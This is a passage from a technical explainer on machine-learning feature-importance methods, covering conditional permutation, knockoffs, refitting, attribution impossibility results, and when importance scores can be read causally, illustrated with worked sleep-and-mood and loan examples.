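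Conditional shuffling also does not change how the trees choose their splits, so the forest still favors correlated features. Strobl and colleagues simulated an outcome from twelve features, of which the first four had correlations of 0.9 with one another and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The fifth was independent, with a coefficient of −5. When each split could choose among several features, the trees picked the fourth feature for their first split more often than the fifth. The fourth has no effect, but the trees favored it because its covariance with the outcome is $0.9 \times (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8$, more than twice the size of the fifth's. Strobl and colleagues still conclude that their conditional scores reflect each feature's impact more reliably than the original scores.

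A neural network has no splits to define the groups for conditional permutation, but an analyst can form them from the data or model how the features depend on one another.

### Modelling a feature from the others

Fisher and colleagues propose a conditional version of model reliance, which measures how much a model uses information found in one feature but not in the others. One way to compute it is to predict the feature from the others, shuffle the prediction errors among the cases and add them back to the predictions. The new values stay close to plausible ones but may fall outside the feature's range. For example, if a feature cannot exceed 1, a prediction of 0.98 plus a shuffled error of 0.05 gives an impossible value of 1.03.

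Borgonovo and colleagues fix this with a method they call GCMR, which does the shuffling on a transformed scale:

1. Replace each value of every feature with the normal score of the same rank, so that the median becomes 0 and the 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96.
2. Fit a flexible regression that predicts the tested feature's score from the scores of the other features.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors among the cases and add them to the predictions.
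4. Convert the new scores back to the original scale by rank, then run the model and compute the rise in loss.

The last conversion returns only values within the observed range. If the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning that their normal scores are jointly normal, the altered cases follow the same distribution as the real ones. Otherwise, the method can fail completely. Suppose $X_1$ is symmetric around zero and $X_2$ is its square. Then $X_2$ determines the size of $X_1$ but not its sign, so the best prediction of the normal score of $X_1$ is always zero. Shuffling the prediction errors is then the same as shuffling $X_1$ independently of $X_2$.

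Knockoffs are another way to produce plausible replacements. A knockoff is an artificial column, made without using the outcomes, that relates to the other features as the original does. Swapping any features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. Statisticians developed knockoffs to select features while limiting the share of false discoveries. To score a feature's importance, the analyst replaces its column with the knockoff, runs the trained model and measures the rise in loss. Borgonovo and colleagues convert the features to normal scores, generate knockoffs from those scores and convert the knockoffs back. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* describes a significance test by Watson and Wright that uses knockoffs to check whether features improve accuracy once other features are known.

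On the ten-feature formula, both new methods worked as Borgonovo and colleagues intended. The exact conditional score for $X_1$ and $X_2$ is 0.1667 when they are independent and 0.0332 when their correlation is 0.9. Averaged over 50 repetitions, the estimates for linear models and networks nearly matched these values, while those for forests varied more. For the linear model, the correct independent score is still 0.1667 at a correlation of 0.9, so most of the fall to 0.0332 occurs because the conditional and independent scores measure different quantities. Extrapolation error therefore explains only part of the difference between 0.0332 and the ordinary permutation score, though Borgonovo and colleagues treat the difference as a correction of that error.

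The Boston Housing results give better evidence of actual extrapolation error. In the regression with products of features, the share of land zoned for large plots had an ordinary permutation score of about 220. Shuffling this one column therefore made the model far worse than predicting the average value for every house, which would give a squared error of only 84. GCMR reduced the score to 0.72. This regression was also the most accurate of the three models on held-out houses, explaining about 92% of the variation, so a model that is accurate on real cases can still make very large errors elsewhere. For the neural network, ordinary permutation made the score for access to highways about four times as high as under GCMR and also inflated the score for the tax rate, but these two features had the highest scores under both methods. The random forest's scores changed much less.

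The knockoff version reduced the score from 220 to only 54, which is 75 times the GCMR result. Under the assumptions of Borgonovo and colleagues' theory, the two scores should agree. The gap suggests that the assumptions fail for these data or that at least one of the estimates is poor. A conditional score also depends on a model of the features, and errors in that model can matter as much as errors in the network.

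Borgonovo and colleagues also tried small changes instead of plausible replacements, using a method based on accumulated local effects (ALE) plots. It divides a feature's range into intervals and compares the model's outputs at the two ends of the interval containing each case. The altered inputs stay near real ones, and the method needs no model of the features. But an index based on half the squared difference shrinks as the intervals narrow. For a feature between 0 and 1 with a coefficient of 1, the index is 0.005 with ten equal intervals and 0.00125 with twenty. In the ten-feature test, this index was far from the exact scores and ranked the features wrongly. A second index divides each difference by the width of the interval. It gave the correlated pair the same scores as the three independent features with a coefficient of 1, which reflects the coefficients correctly but ignores how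 much information the pair shares.

### Training the model again

Refitting avoids extrapolation because the new model is trained without the feature's information. The analyst can drop the column, as in LOCO, or shuffle it and train on the shuffled data. Hooker and Mentch prefer shuffling because it keeps the number of features the same, which makes the two models easier to compare. In their simulations with 200 cases per dataset, refitting and conditional permutation gave the same feature ranking, up to random variation, for forests, networks and linear models. All the methods lowered the scores of $X_1$ and $X_2$ when they were correlated.

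Retraining without each feature requires at least one more training run per feature, so 30 features need 30 more networks, and more if the analyst repeats the training to average out its randomness. The score also describes what the training procedure can achieve without the feature, rather than the network in use, so it is no help to someone auditing a program that is already making decisions.

Even refitting can mislead, since Hooker and colleagues cite work by Mentch and Zhou showing that adding a column of noise can improve a model's predictions when the features predict the outcome only weakly. They therefore recommend replacing the feature with draws from its distribution given the others, then training a new model on the altered data. They regard this combination as "essentially the gold standard", although it requires a model of the features as well as the extra training.

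### Complications and deaths in hospitals

Conditioning changes which association a score measures, and people may mistake the result for a causal effect because it "adjusts" for other features. Strobl and colleagues illustrate conditional importance with a study by Silber and Rosenbaum of complications after surgery. Hospitals with more complications also had more deaths, but the association disappeared once the researchers accounted for severity of illness. If severity means how ill the patients were on arrival, it is a common cause of complications and deaths, and the conditional score of zero correctly suggests that complications did not cause the deaths.

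Suppose instead that a hospital records severity two days after surgery. Severity could then be a mediator, like crowding at the lake, because complications make patients sicker and the sickest patients die. The conditional score for complications could again be zero, even though preventing them would save lives.

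## Why the scores cannot separate cause from association

Whether complications cause deaths depended, in the hospital example, on what severity meant and when the hospital recorded it. No importance score contains that information. The problem affects every global method, for reasons that follow from what the methods take as input:

1. A global method computes its result from a trained model and a sample of cases.
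2. Training computes the model from another sample of the same population.
3. The result therefore depends on the world only through the joint distribution of the features and the outcome, meaning how often each combination of values occurs.
4. Different causal structures can produce the same joint distribution.
5. When they do, the method gives the same result under all of them, apart from chance differences between samples.

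More data and better models shrink the chance differences in step 5, but they don't affect step 4. A better rule for interpreting the scores doesn't help either. If a rule correctly classifies a feature as a cause 90% of the time under one structure, it will wrongly classify it as a cause 90% of the time under another structure that has the same distribution but in which the feature has no effect.

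### Three worlds with the same data

Suppose a survey records whether each person sleeps badly ($X = 1$) and whether they have a low mood ($Y = 1$). Half the people sleep badly, half have a low mood, and the two answers agree for 80% of people. At least three causal structures could produce these figures.

In one world, sleep affects mood. Each person sleeps well or badly with equal probability, and their mood matches their sleep 80% of the time. In a second world, mood affects sleep in the same way. In a third, sleep doesn't affect mood, but a hidden illness $U$ affects both. Half the people have the illness and always sleep badly, while the other half always sleep well. Mood is bad in 80% of people with the illness and good in 80% of people without it.

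In each world, 40% of people have both problems, 40% have neither, 10% only sleep badly and 10% only have a low mood. A classifier trained on enough of these records will learn to predict $Y = X$ and be wrong for 20% of people. Shuffling the sleep answers makes them unrelated to mood, so the error rises to 50% and the permutation importance is 0.3. The effect of setting $X$ is the difference between $P(Y = 1 \mid do(X = 1))$ and $P(Y = 1 \mid do(X = 0))$.

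| World | Error before shuffling | Error after shuffling | Permutation importance | Effect of setting $X$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep affects mood | 20% | 50% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Mood affects sleep | 20% | 50% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Hidden illness affects both | 20% | 50% | 0.3 | 0 |

If a treatment gave everyone good sleep, the share of people with a low mood would fall from 50% to 20% in the first world and stay at 50% in the other two. More elaborate versions of the score cannot separate these worlds either. Conditional permutation also gives 0.3, because there are no other features to condition on. Dropping the feature and refitting gives 0.3 too, because no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy without the sleep answers.

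We can't even tell the direction of the effect from the survey. Suppose every bad sleeper would have a low mood if they slept well, but 20% of them avoid it because they sleep badly. Suppose 20% of good sleepers have a low mood, but none of them would if they slept badly. The survey results would be the same, but the treatment would raise the share of people with a low mood from 50% to 60%. Without assumptions about hidden causes, the effect of setting $X$ could lie anywhere between −0.2 and 0.8.

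SP-LIME and GAM also give the same output in all three worlds. Suppose the model returns the probability of a low mood, which is 0.8 for bad sleepers and 0.2 for good sleepers. Changing the sleep answer moves the output by 0.6, so LIME gives sleep a weight of 0.6 for every bad sleeper and −0.6 for every good one. Each entry in SP-LIME's matrix is then 0.6, so its choice of cases is arbitrary. GAM turns every attribution into a share of 1 for sleep, so the distance between any two people is zero. The weight of 0.6 is easy to read causally because it equals the true effect in the first world.

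Because permutation importance uses the true outcomes, it can reveal that an association is missing from a population, which SP-LIME and GAM cannot. In a town where sleep and mood are unrelated, the classifier would be wrong for half the people both before and after the sleep values were shuffled, so the importance of sleep would be zero. SP-LIME and GAM would return the same results as before, because the model has not changed.

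### A cause with a score of zero

The opposite error is just as easy to produce. Suppose bad sleep lowers mood only by making people tired. Tiredness, $M$, matches sleep for 90% of people, and mood matches tiredness for 90%. Sleep and mood match when both links hold or both fail, with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. The total effect of sleep on mood is $0.82 - 0.18 = 0.64$.

A model that receives both features does best by predicting $Y = M$ and ignoring sleep, which adds nothing once tiredness is known. Its error is 10%, the importance of tiredness is 0.4 and the importance of sleep is zero. If the survey had not asked about tiredness, the model would have used sleep instead. Its error would have been 18% and the importance of sleep 0.32, but the effect of sleep on mood would still have been 0.64.

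A score of zero doesn't prove that a mediator is present, just as a score of 0.3 didn't prove a cause. Suppose anaemia causes tiredness, which causes both bad sleep and low mood, each matching tiredness 90% of the time. Sleep, tiredness and mood have the same joint distribution as before, so the scores are the same, but sleep now has no effect on mood.

Raskutti and colleagues use a similar chain with perfect links, so that $M = X$ and $Y = M$. This is enough to prove that a cause can add no information about the outcome once the mediator is known. But sleep and tiredness would then be exact copies, so tiredness would also add nothing once sleep was known, and a model could use either one alone. The 90% version avoids this.

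### Effects of the outcome

The models so far have used features that were plausible causes of the outcome. A model can also use effects of the outcome, like the ambulances at the lake, and features that neither cause the outcome nor result from it. Molnar and colleagues simulated data from linear equations in which every coefficient and noise variance was 1, then fitted a linear model to five features. The model explained 94.3% of the variation in $Y$. All five of its coefficients had absolute values between 0.32 and 0.35, and only the one for $X_3$ was negative, even though $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$ do not cause $Y$.

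One set of equations that reproduces these figures shows how this can happen. Let $X_1$ and $X_3$ be independent, each with a variance of 1, and let

$$X_2 = X_1 + \varepsilon_2, \quad Y = X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon_Y, \quad X_4 = Y + X_3 + \varepsilon_4, \quad X_5 = Y + \varepsilon_5 .$$

The best linear prediction of $Y$ then has coefficients of size 1/3, with a minus sign for $X_3$, and explains 17/18 (94.4%) of the variation. The formula $2b_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$ from the ice cream example gives the permutation importances.

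| Feature | Relation to $Y$ | Coefficient | Permutation importance | Change in $Y$ from raising the feature by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | Cause, directly and through $X_2$ | 1/3 | 0.22 | 2 |
| $X_2$ | Cause | 1/3 | 0.44 | 1 |
| $X_3$ | Neither cause nor effect | −1/3 | 0.22 | 0 |
| $X_4$ | Effect | 1/3 | 1.78 | 0 |
| $X_5$ | Effect | 1/3 | 1.56 | 0 |

The two effects of $Y$ have by far the highest scores, while $X_1$, which has the largest influence on $Y$, ties for the lowest. $X_3$ is independent of $Y$, but the model uses it to interpret $X_4$. If both are high, $X_3$ explains part of the high value of $X_4$, so $Y$ is probably lower than $X_4$ alone would suggest. Someone who read the coefficient of $X_3$ causally would try to reduce $Y$ by raising $X_3$, but this would not change $Y$.

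Because of problems like this, Cheng and colleagues exclude every effect of the outcome from the features before they interpret a change in a model's output causally. An analyst can often do this by checking when each feature was recorded, but neither the model nor its scores contain that information.

### Selected samples

The way a dataset was put together can also create an association. Suppose sleep and mood are unrelated, and each of the four combinations describes a quarter of the population. A data-cleaning program flags bad sleep with a good mood, and good sleep with a low mood, as probable typing errors, and deletes three quarters of those records. Records in which the two answers agree make up 50% of the original survey, and the surviving records in which they disagree make up 12.5%, so the answers agree in 80% of the cleaned data.

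This is a fourth world with the same table as the other three. The importance of sleep is 0.3 and its effect is zero. Testing the classifier on held-out records doesn't help if they come from the same cleaned file. An uncleaned sample would expose the problem, since the classifier would be wrong half the time with or without shuffling. It would not expose the hidden illness or the reversed direction, because in those worlds the association exists in the whole population.

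The data do rule out some causal structures. If nobody had deleted any records, 80% agreement would be strong evidence against a structure in which sleep and mood had no causal connection of any kind. Choosing among the remaining structures requires an experiment or an assumption that excludes the others.

### Five kinds of irrelevance

The examples so far are special cases of a general scheme by Raskutti and colleagues, who define five senses in which a feature can be irrelevant. They call each one a "null importance", by analogy with a null hypothesis in statistics. Most come with a measure that equals zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant in that sense. The last two columns of the table apply the definitions to sleep in two of the examples above.

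| Sense | Measure that is zero when feature $j$ is irrelevant | Sleep, when a hidden illness affects both | Sleep, when it acts through tiredness and the model has both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Largest change in the output of $f$ between inputs that differ only in feature $j$ | Relevant | Irrelevant |
| Marginal statistical | $I(X_j; Y)$ | Relevant | Relevant |
| Conditional statistical | $I(X_j; Y \mid X_{-j})$ | Relevant | Irrelevant |
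| Predictive | Lowest achievable loss without feature $j$, minus the lowest with it | Relevant | Irrelevant |
| Causal | Largest distance between the distributions of $Y$ under $do(X_j = x_j)$ and $do(X_j = x'_j)$ | Irrelevant | Relevant |

Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of association that is zero only if two variables are independent. In both examples, the causal row differs from the functional, conditional and predictive rows, which are the three senses of importance that importance methods most often address.

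Irrelevance in the functional sense can also be local. A feature may be irrelevant to the output everywhere, only near a particular input, or only in that the output's slope with respect to it is zero at that input. Each version implies the next, but not the reverse. Raskutti and colleagues applied several attribution methods to a network that recognises handwritten digits. For correctly classified images, maps of the slopes were almost blank, because the network's output was so close to certainty that small changes to a pixel barely moved it. Integrated gradients, which also uses slopes further from the image, still showed which pixels mattered.

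The five senses sometimes coincide, and Raskutti and colleagues prove four results about when they do.

The functional and conditional senses agree if the outcome is a function of the features with no noise, that function is smooth enough in feature $j$, and feature $j$ still varies continuously once the other features are known. This result is about the function that generates the outcome, so it applies to a trained network only if the network has learned that function exactly. Real outcomes also nearly always include noise.

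The conditional and predictive senses agree when the class of models is rich enough and the loss scores the whole predicted distribution. They can differ under squared error, which tests only whether the feature changes the average outcome. They can also differ when the class of models is too limited. Suppose $Y = X_1^2$, with $X_1$ spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the dataset has a second column containing $X_1^2$. The second column adds no information to the first, but a linear model predicts $Y$ perfectly with the second column and can do no better than predicting the average of $Y$ without it.

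The marginal and causal senses agree when the feature is assigned at random. The proof also requires that every value considered has some chance of being assigned, and that a person who receives a value responds as they would if someone had set it deliberately.

If feature $j$ is independent of the other features, conditional irrelevance implies marginal irrelevance. The converse is false, as the example of two switches controlling one lamp shows. Raskutti and colleagues give another counterexample, but it doesn't work because it sets $Y = X_1$ and makes $X_2$ an unrelated coin toss, which adds no information about $Y$ whether or not $X_1$ is known.

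Only the third of these results, on random assignment, involves the causal sense. When the data are not randomised, the scheme offers no way to get from any of the other four senses to the causal one.

### What a zero permutation importance identifies

Raskutti and colleagues classify permutation importance inconsistently. They introduce it alongside measures of predictive relevance, later group it with measures of functional sensitivity, and omit it from their table of theoretical guarantees. A short derivation suggests that the second classification is more accurate.

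Suppose a model returns the exact average outcome for every combination of features, $f(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$, and the loss is squared error. Its errors $Y - f(X)$ then average zero whatever the features are. The replacement value $X'_j$ comes from an unrelated case, so the errors are also uncorrelated with the change that it makes to the output. Expanding the square leaves

$$e_{\text{switch}} - e_{\text{orig}} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(f(X_j, X_{-j}) - f(X'_j, X_{-j})\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

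The score is the average squared change in the output, and the outcome no longer appears in the formula. In the sleep survey, shuffling changes an answer half the time, and each change moves the output by 0.6, so the score is $0.5 \times 0.36 = 0.18$ in all three worlds. For an exact model, a score of zero means that shuffling the feature never changes the output, so the feature is functionally irrelevant for the inputs that shuffling creates. This holds even when the features are correlated.

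A feature that the model ignores always scores zero, but in an imperfect model a feature can also score zero because the model fitted noise to it, or because shuffling corrects as many errors as it introduces. The scores match the predictive sense of irrelevance less well. Each of the two thermometers at the ice cream stall is irrelevant in that sense because the other can replace it, yet both score 800 in a model that averages them.

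SP-LIME and GAM rely on local attributions for their information about the model, so they can address only functional relevance. Integrated gradients gives zero to a feature that has no influence on the output along the path from the baseline. It can also give zero to an influential feature if that feature raises the output along one part of the path and lowers it by the same amount along another. GAM would then report a share of zero for a feature that the model uses.

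### The simulations and a cancer dataset

Raskutti and colleagues tested these distinctions on ten kinds of artificial data. Each dataset had 50, 500 or 5,000 cases, with six features that had a designed relation to the outcome and twelve columns of independent noise. They applied permutation importance and integrated gradients to the true response function instead of a trained model, so training errors could not affect the results. For each method, they measured the share of total importance assigned to features that were irrelevant in a given sense.

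Permutation importance, integrated gradients and a score based on average response curves identified the same features in every kind of data, as expected from the derivation for exact models. They handled curved effects and interactions well, whereas simple correlation missed them.

One design contained two chains of three features, in which each feature influenced the next and only the last one in each chain appeared in the response function. The four earlier features all affect the outcome, but their permutation importance must be zero because the function does not use them. Correlation correctly gave these indirect causes high scores, but it measures association, and in another design it gave high scores to near-copies of the true causes, even though the copies had no effect of their own.

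The other design had hidden common causes. The six designed features were noisy measurements of hidden variables that determined the outcome, so none of the 18 features had any effect. Any method that assigns importance must then assign 100% of it to causally irrelevant features. The results omit this comparison, so the simulations illustrate confounding but don't measure how badly each method handles it. In a design with pairs of nearly identical features, Raskutti and colleagues also seem to have mislabeled the second member of each pair as causally irrelevant. The formula that generates the outcome includes that feature, so changing it would change the outcome.

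They also used 300 molecular measurements to predict whether each of 461 breast tumours was ductal or lobular. Integrated gradients gave high importance to the protein beta-catenin, and the predicted class changed abruptly with its level, but knockoffs gave no evidence that it added information to the other measurements. One microRNA scored highly under knockoffs and the lasso, although the average prediction barely changed with its level. A laboratory could reasonably start by altering either molecule in an experiment, but none of the rankings shows that doing so would change a tumour.

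### Changing the program's input

The one causal conclusion we can still draw is that inputs cause the program's output, as Janzing and colleagues argue. Switching the sleep answer from good to bad raises the predicted probability of a low mood from 0.2 to 0.8 in all three worlds, even the one where mood affects sleep.

Shuffling a feature is a randomised experiment on the program, and it meets the conditions of the result on random assignment. If shuffling the feature changes the loss in either direction, the feature must affect the program's output for at least some cases. But each person's mood was settled before the analyst shuffled anything, so the experiment can't show what would have changed that mood.

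Attributions support much weaker conclusions about the program than direct changes to its input do. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider somebody who has the attributions for one input and wants to know how the output responds to small changes in one feature. A loan applicant, for instance, may want to know whether a higher income would raise their chance of approval. Suppose they earn £40,000 and the baseline is £20,000, and consider two possible models:

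| Income | Approval probability, model A | Approval probability, model B |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 (baseline) | 50% | 50% |
| £30,000 | 30% | 70% |
| £40,000 (applicant) | 50% | 50% |
| £50,000 | 70% | 30% |

If the other features are at their baseline values, integrated gradients gives income an attribution of zero in both models, because the attributions must add up to the difference between a model's outputs at £40,000 and £20,000, and those outputs are equal. Yet earning more would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B. The attribution correctly describes how the model treats those two incomes, but the applicant asked about a different comparison.

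Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this failure occurs generally in attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions for every input $x$ add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output over the baseline distribution. It is linear if, whenever $f$ is a sum of functions of one feature each, the attribution for a feature depends only on that feature's own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

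The theorem needs two further conditions. Let the question concern values of feature $j$ within a distance $\delta$ of $x_j$.

- The feature can take every value in some interval that contains this neighbourhood, and the baseline distribution puts some probability on the part of the interval outside the neighbourhood.
- For each behaviour that the user wants to distinguish, the class of possible models includes every continuous function that follows that behaviour inside the neighbourhood and consists of two linear pieces outside it.

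Neural networks with the common ReLU activation can represent any such function if they are large enough and the behaviour inside the neighbourhood is itself piecewise linear. Under these conditions, for any behaviour near $x_j$ and any number $\phi$, some model in the class has that behaviour and gives feature $j$ the attribution $\phi$. Now take any rule that uses the attributions to decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. Let its specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer among models with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity the lowest among models with the second. Then

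$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity} .$$

Tossing a coin achieves equality, with 0.5 for each.

This worst-case result covers every model in the class, including many that no training procedure would produce, so it does not prove that attributions are useless for typical networks. Bilodeau and colleagues also examine ordinary cases. For the simple models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, they prove that under a mild condition on the baseline, the sign of the attribution at $x = 1$ disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well attributions showed which way to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients, which the theorem does not cover, did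 much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images.

The theorem concerns the attributions for a single input, so it doesn't apply directly to a summary of many. An analyst who also had the attribution for an applicant on £50,000 could tell the two models apart, because the attribution would be +20 percentage points under model A and −20 under model B. GAM loses this difference in sign when it takes absolute values. SP-LIME keeps the signs in the explanations it displays, but it may not select the cases that would reveal the difference.

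The applicant could also ask the lender to run the model with a higher income. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this direct approach works whenever there is a limit $L$ on how steeply the output can change. Checking $n$ random values of the feature never gives a false alarm, and it detects a change in output of at least $\varepsilon$ with probability

$$1 - \Bigl(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n .$$

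With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs of the model detect the change 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, detecting the change more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs.

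## When a causal reading is justified

The survey of sleep and mood fits all three possible worlds, but an analyst may know something that the survey doesn't record. If a coin toss had decided who slept badly, only the first world would remain possible, and the model's change in output of 0.6 would equal the effect on mood. Several published results specify what an analyst must know before a score or plot has a causal meaning. Each relies on an assumption that rules out rival causal structures, so how far to trust the causal reading depends on the evidence for that assumption.

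### Permutation importance as a treatment effect

Shuffling a feature is an intervention on a model, not in the world like a medical trial. Fisher and colleagues show that the two kinds of intervention are closely related when the model is the true regression function, which gives the exact average outcome for every combination of features.

Their Proposition 19 concerns a feature $T$ that is 1 for people who get a treatment and 0 for everyone else. Let $C$ be the other features, $Y_1$ the outcome a person would have with the treatment, and $Y_0$ the outcome without it. The conditional average treatment effect is the average difference among people with the same values of $C$:

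$$\mathrm{CATE}(c) = \mathbb{E}[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid C = c].$$

The proposition has four conditions:

- The model is the true regression function, $f_0(t, c) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid T = t, C = c]$.
- The loss is squared error.
- Among people with the same $C$, the pair $(Y_1, Y_0)$ is independent of $T$. This is conditional ignorability, or no unmeasured confounding.
- For every value of $C$, some people get the treatment and some do not. This is positivity.

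The model reliance of $f_0$ on the treatment is then

$$MR(f_0) = 1 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid T, C)} \sum_{t \in \{0,1\}} \Bigl\{ \mathbb{E}(Y_1 - Y_0 \mid T = t)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathrm{CATE}(C) \mid T = t\bigr) \Bigr\}.$$

The denominator is the ordinary loss of $f_0$. A squared average plus a variance is an average square, so the difference form of permutation importance is simpler:

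$$e_{\text{switch}} - e_{\text{orig}} = \mathrm{Var}(T) \sum_{t \in \{0,1\}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{CATE}(C)^2 \mid T = t\bigr].$$

In the world where sleep affects mood, half the people sleep badly, so $\mathrm{Var}(T) = 0.25$. Bad sleep raises the chance of a low mood by 0.6, and there are no other features. The formula gives $0.25 \times (0.36 + 0.36) = 0.18$, the same score as the earlier calculation under squared loss. The ordinary loss is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$, so model reliance is $1 + 0.18/0.16 = 2.125$.

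The score is also 0.18 in the other two worlds, where sleep has no effect on anyone's mood. In those worlds, each person's $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ both equal their actual mood, which is associated with sleep, so ignorability fails.

Even when all four conditions hold, squaring discards much of what a doctor would want to know:

| Share of people treated | Effect on the probability of the outcome | Permutation importance |
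|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.6 for everyone | 0.18 |
| 50% | −0.6 for everyone | 0.18 |
| 50% | +0.6 for half of people, −0.6 for the rest | 0.18 |
| 50% | +0.2 for everyone | 0.02 |
| 1% | +0.6 for everyone | 0.007 |

The first three treatments have the same score, although one raises the probability for everyone, another lowers it for everyone, and the third has an average effect of zero. The third scores 0.18 only if $C$ records which half each person belongs to. Otherwise, the effects cancel within every group and the score is zero. In the last row, a rare treatment with a large effect scores below a common one with a small effect, so a ranking by importance may not match a ranking by effect.

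The best evidence for ignorability is random assignment. In an observational study, the evidence comes from knowing how people came to be treated. The data alone cannot confirm ignorability, because nobody is observed both with and without the treatment. Positivity is easier to check, at least when $C$ has few possible values, by counting the treated and untreated people at each value.

The proposition applies to one feature at a time. A trial that randomises a drug justifies a causal reading of the drug's score, but not of the scores for diet and income in the same model. The values of the features in $C$ must also be determined before the treatment. If $C$ includes tiredness, which mediates sleep's effect on mood, ignorability fails and sleep scores zero despite its total effect of 0.64.

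### Partial dependence and the back-door criterion

A partial dependence plot keeps the sign that squaring removes. To draw one for feature $j$, the analyst sets the feature to a value $x$ in every case, leaves the other features alone, runs the model and averages the outputs. Repeating this for a range of values gives the curve

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x, X_{-j})\bigr].$$

The partial dependence formula is also Janzing and colleagues' formula for the effect of an input on a program's output. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) points out that it matches back-door adjustment, Pearl's formula for $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$, with the model's other features as the adjustment set. If the model returns the exact average outcome for given feature values, and the other features are a valid adjustment set, the partial dependence plot shows the average outcome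 that would result from setting the feature to each value.

A back-door path between $X$ and $Y$ begins with an arrow pointing into $X$, as in sales ← weather → drownings. Under the back-door criterion, as the survey *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning* defines it, $Z$ is suitable if it contains no effects of $X$ and blocks every back-door path. Including a common cause or a mediator in $Z$ blocks the path that runs through it. A collider, which is a variable with two arrows of the path pointing into it, blocks the path by itself, but including it in $Z$ opens the path.

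The lake example shows how much depends on this choice:

| Feature plotted | Other feature in the model | Partial dependence | Chance of a drowning if somebody set the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, high or low | Weather | 6% or 6% | 6% or 6% |
| Crowding, high or low | Weather | 11% or 1% | 11% or 1% |
| Weather, hot or cool | Crowding | 6% or 6% | 10% or 2% |

The last two rows come from a single model. Its plot for crowding is correct because weather is a valid adjustment set for crowding. Its plot for weather is flat because it holds crowding fixed, and crowding mediates the effect of weather on drownings. A model without crowding would give the right answer for weather, although it would predict drownings less accurately.

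The causal knowledge here is the graph, and the analyst can test only part of it against data. The lake graph implies that sales and drownings are unrelated among hot days, which enough records could refute. But in the example with tiredness, two graphs fit the same data. If sleep affects mood through tiredness, the analyst should leave tiredness out, and the plot for sleep rises by the correct 0.64. If anaemia causes tiredness, which causes both bad sleep and low mood, the analyst should include tiredness, and the plot is correctly flat. An analyst who assumes the wrong graph reports no effect in the first case and an effect of 0.64 in the second.

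Averaging can also hide effects. A drug that helps half of patients and harms the other half equally has a flat partial dependence plot. If the features record which patients it helps, plotting a separate curve for each patient would reveal the two groups.

### When a change in output marks a direct cause

Cheng and colleagues ask only whether a feature is a direct cause of the outcome. They switch a yes/no feature from 0 to 1 in every case, hold the other features fixed, and average the change in output. This average is the difference between two points on a partial dependence plot. A direct cause affects the outcome without acting through another variable in the graph, so in the lake graph crowding is a direct cause of drownings but weather is not.

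Their Theorem 1 states that the average change is nonzero if and only if the feature is a direct cause, provided that:

- The data are faithful to the causal graph, meaning that variables are independent in the data only where the structure of the graph requires it. This rules out effects that cancel by coincidence.
- The model represents the probability of the outcome exactly for every combination of features.
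- There are no unobserved variables.
- None of the features is an effect of the outcome, direct or indirect.

The proof uses the fact that, in a causal graph, once all the direct causes of the outcome are known, only the outcome's own effects can add information about it. An exact model that receives all the direct causes therefore ignores every other feature these conditions allow.

The theorem is slightly wrong as stated, because changes in opposite directions can average to zero. Suppose half of patients have a trait. Without a drug, half of patients recover, with or without the trait. With the drug, 80% of patients with the trait recover but only 20% of the others do. Doctors give the drug to 80% of patients with the trait and 20% of those without. No two of the three variables are independent, with or without the third held fixed, so the data are faithful to a graph with an arrow between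 every pair. The drug is a direct cause of recovery, but the average change in output is $0.5 \times 0.3 - 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0$.

Averaging the squared changes makes the theorem true, provided every combination of feature values can occur. For an exact model under squared loss, a feature's permutation importance is the average squared change in output after that feature is shuffled. Under the same conditions, the direct causes of a yes/no outcome are therefore exactly the features with positive permutation importance.

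### Hidden causes

Theorem 2 allows some direct causes of the outcome to be unobserved. Cheng and colleagues call a recorded feature an activator if it causes the unobserved variable, and a proxy if the unobserved variable causes it. They state that direct causes, activators and proxies all have nonzero average changes if every unobserved direct cause has an activator or a proxy.

Activators and proxies both count as successful finds in this theorem, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to change the outcome. An activator affects the outcome through the hidden variable, while a proxy may not affect it at all. In the example where a hidden illness causes both bad sleep and low mood, sleep is a proxy with an average change of 0.6, so it counts as a success even though treating bad sleep would not improve anyone's mood. Ice cream sales would also count if hot weather were an unrecorded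 direct cause of drownings.

Theorem 3 lists the ways a feature can have a nonzero change without being any of these. It may cause a proxy, or share a hidden ancestor with one. Suppose people sleep badly exactly when their street is noisy or they have a hidden illness, which also lowers mood. Noise and illness each affect half of people, independently, and the illness raises the chance of low mood from 20% to 80%. A bad sleeper on a quiet street must be ill, so has an 80% chance of low mood. A bad sleeper on a noisy street is ill only half the time, so has a 50% chance. The model will therefore predict a lower chance of low mood for bad sleepers when their street is noisy, as if noise protected them.

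The third kind of false link arises if bad sleep also lowers mood directly. Bad sleep is then both a collider on the path from noise to mood and a cause of mood, which makes the path an inducing path.

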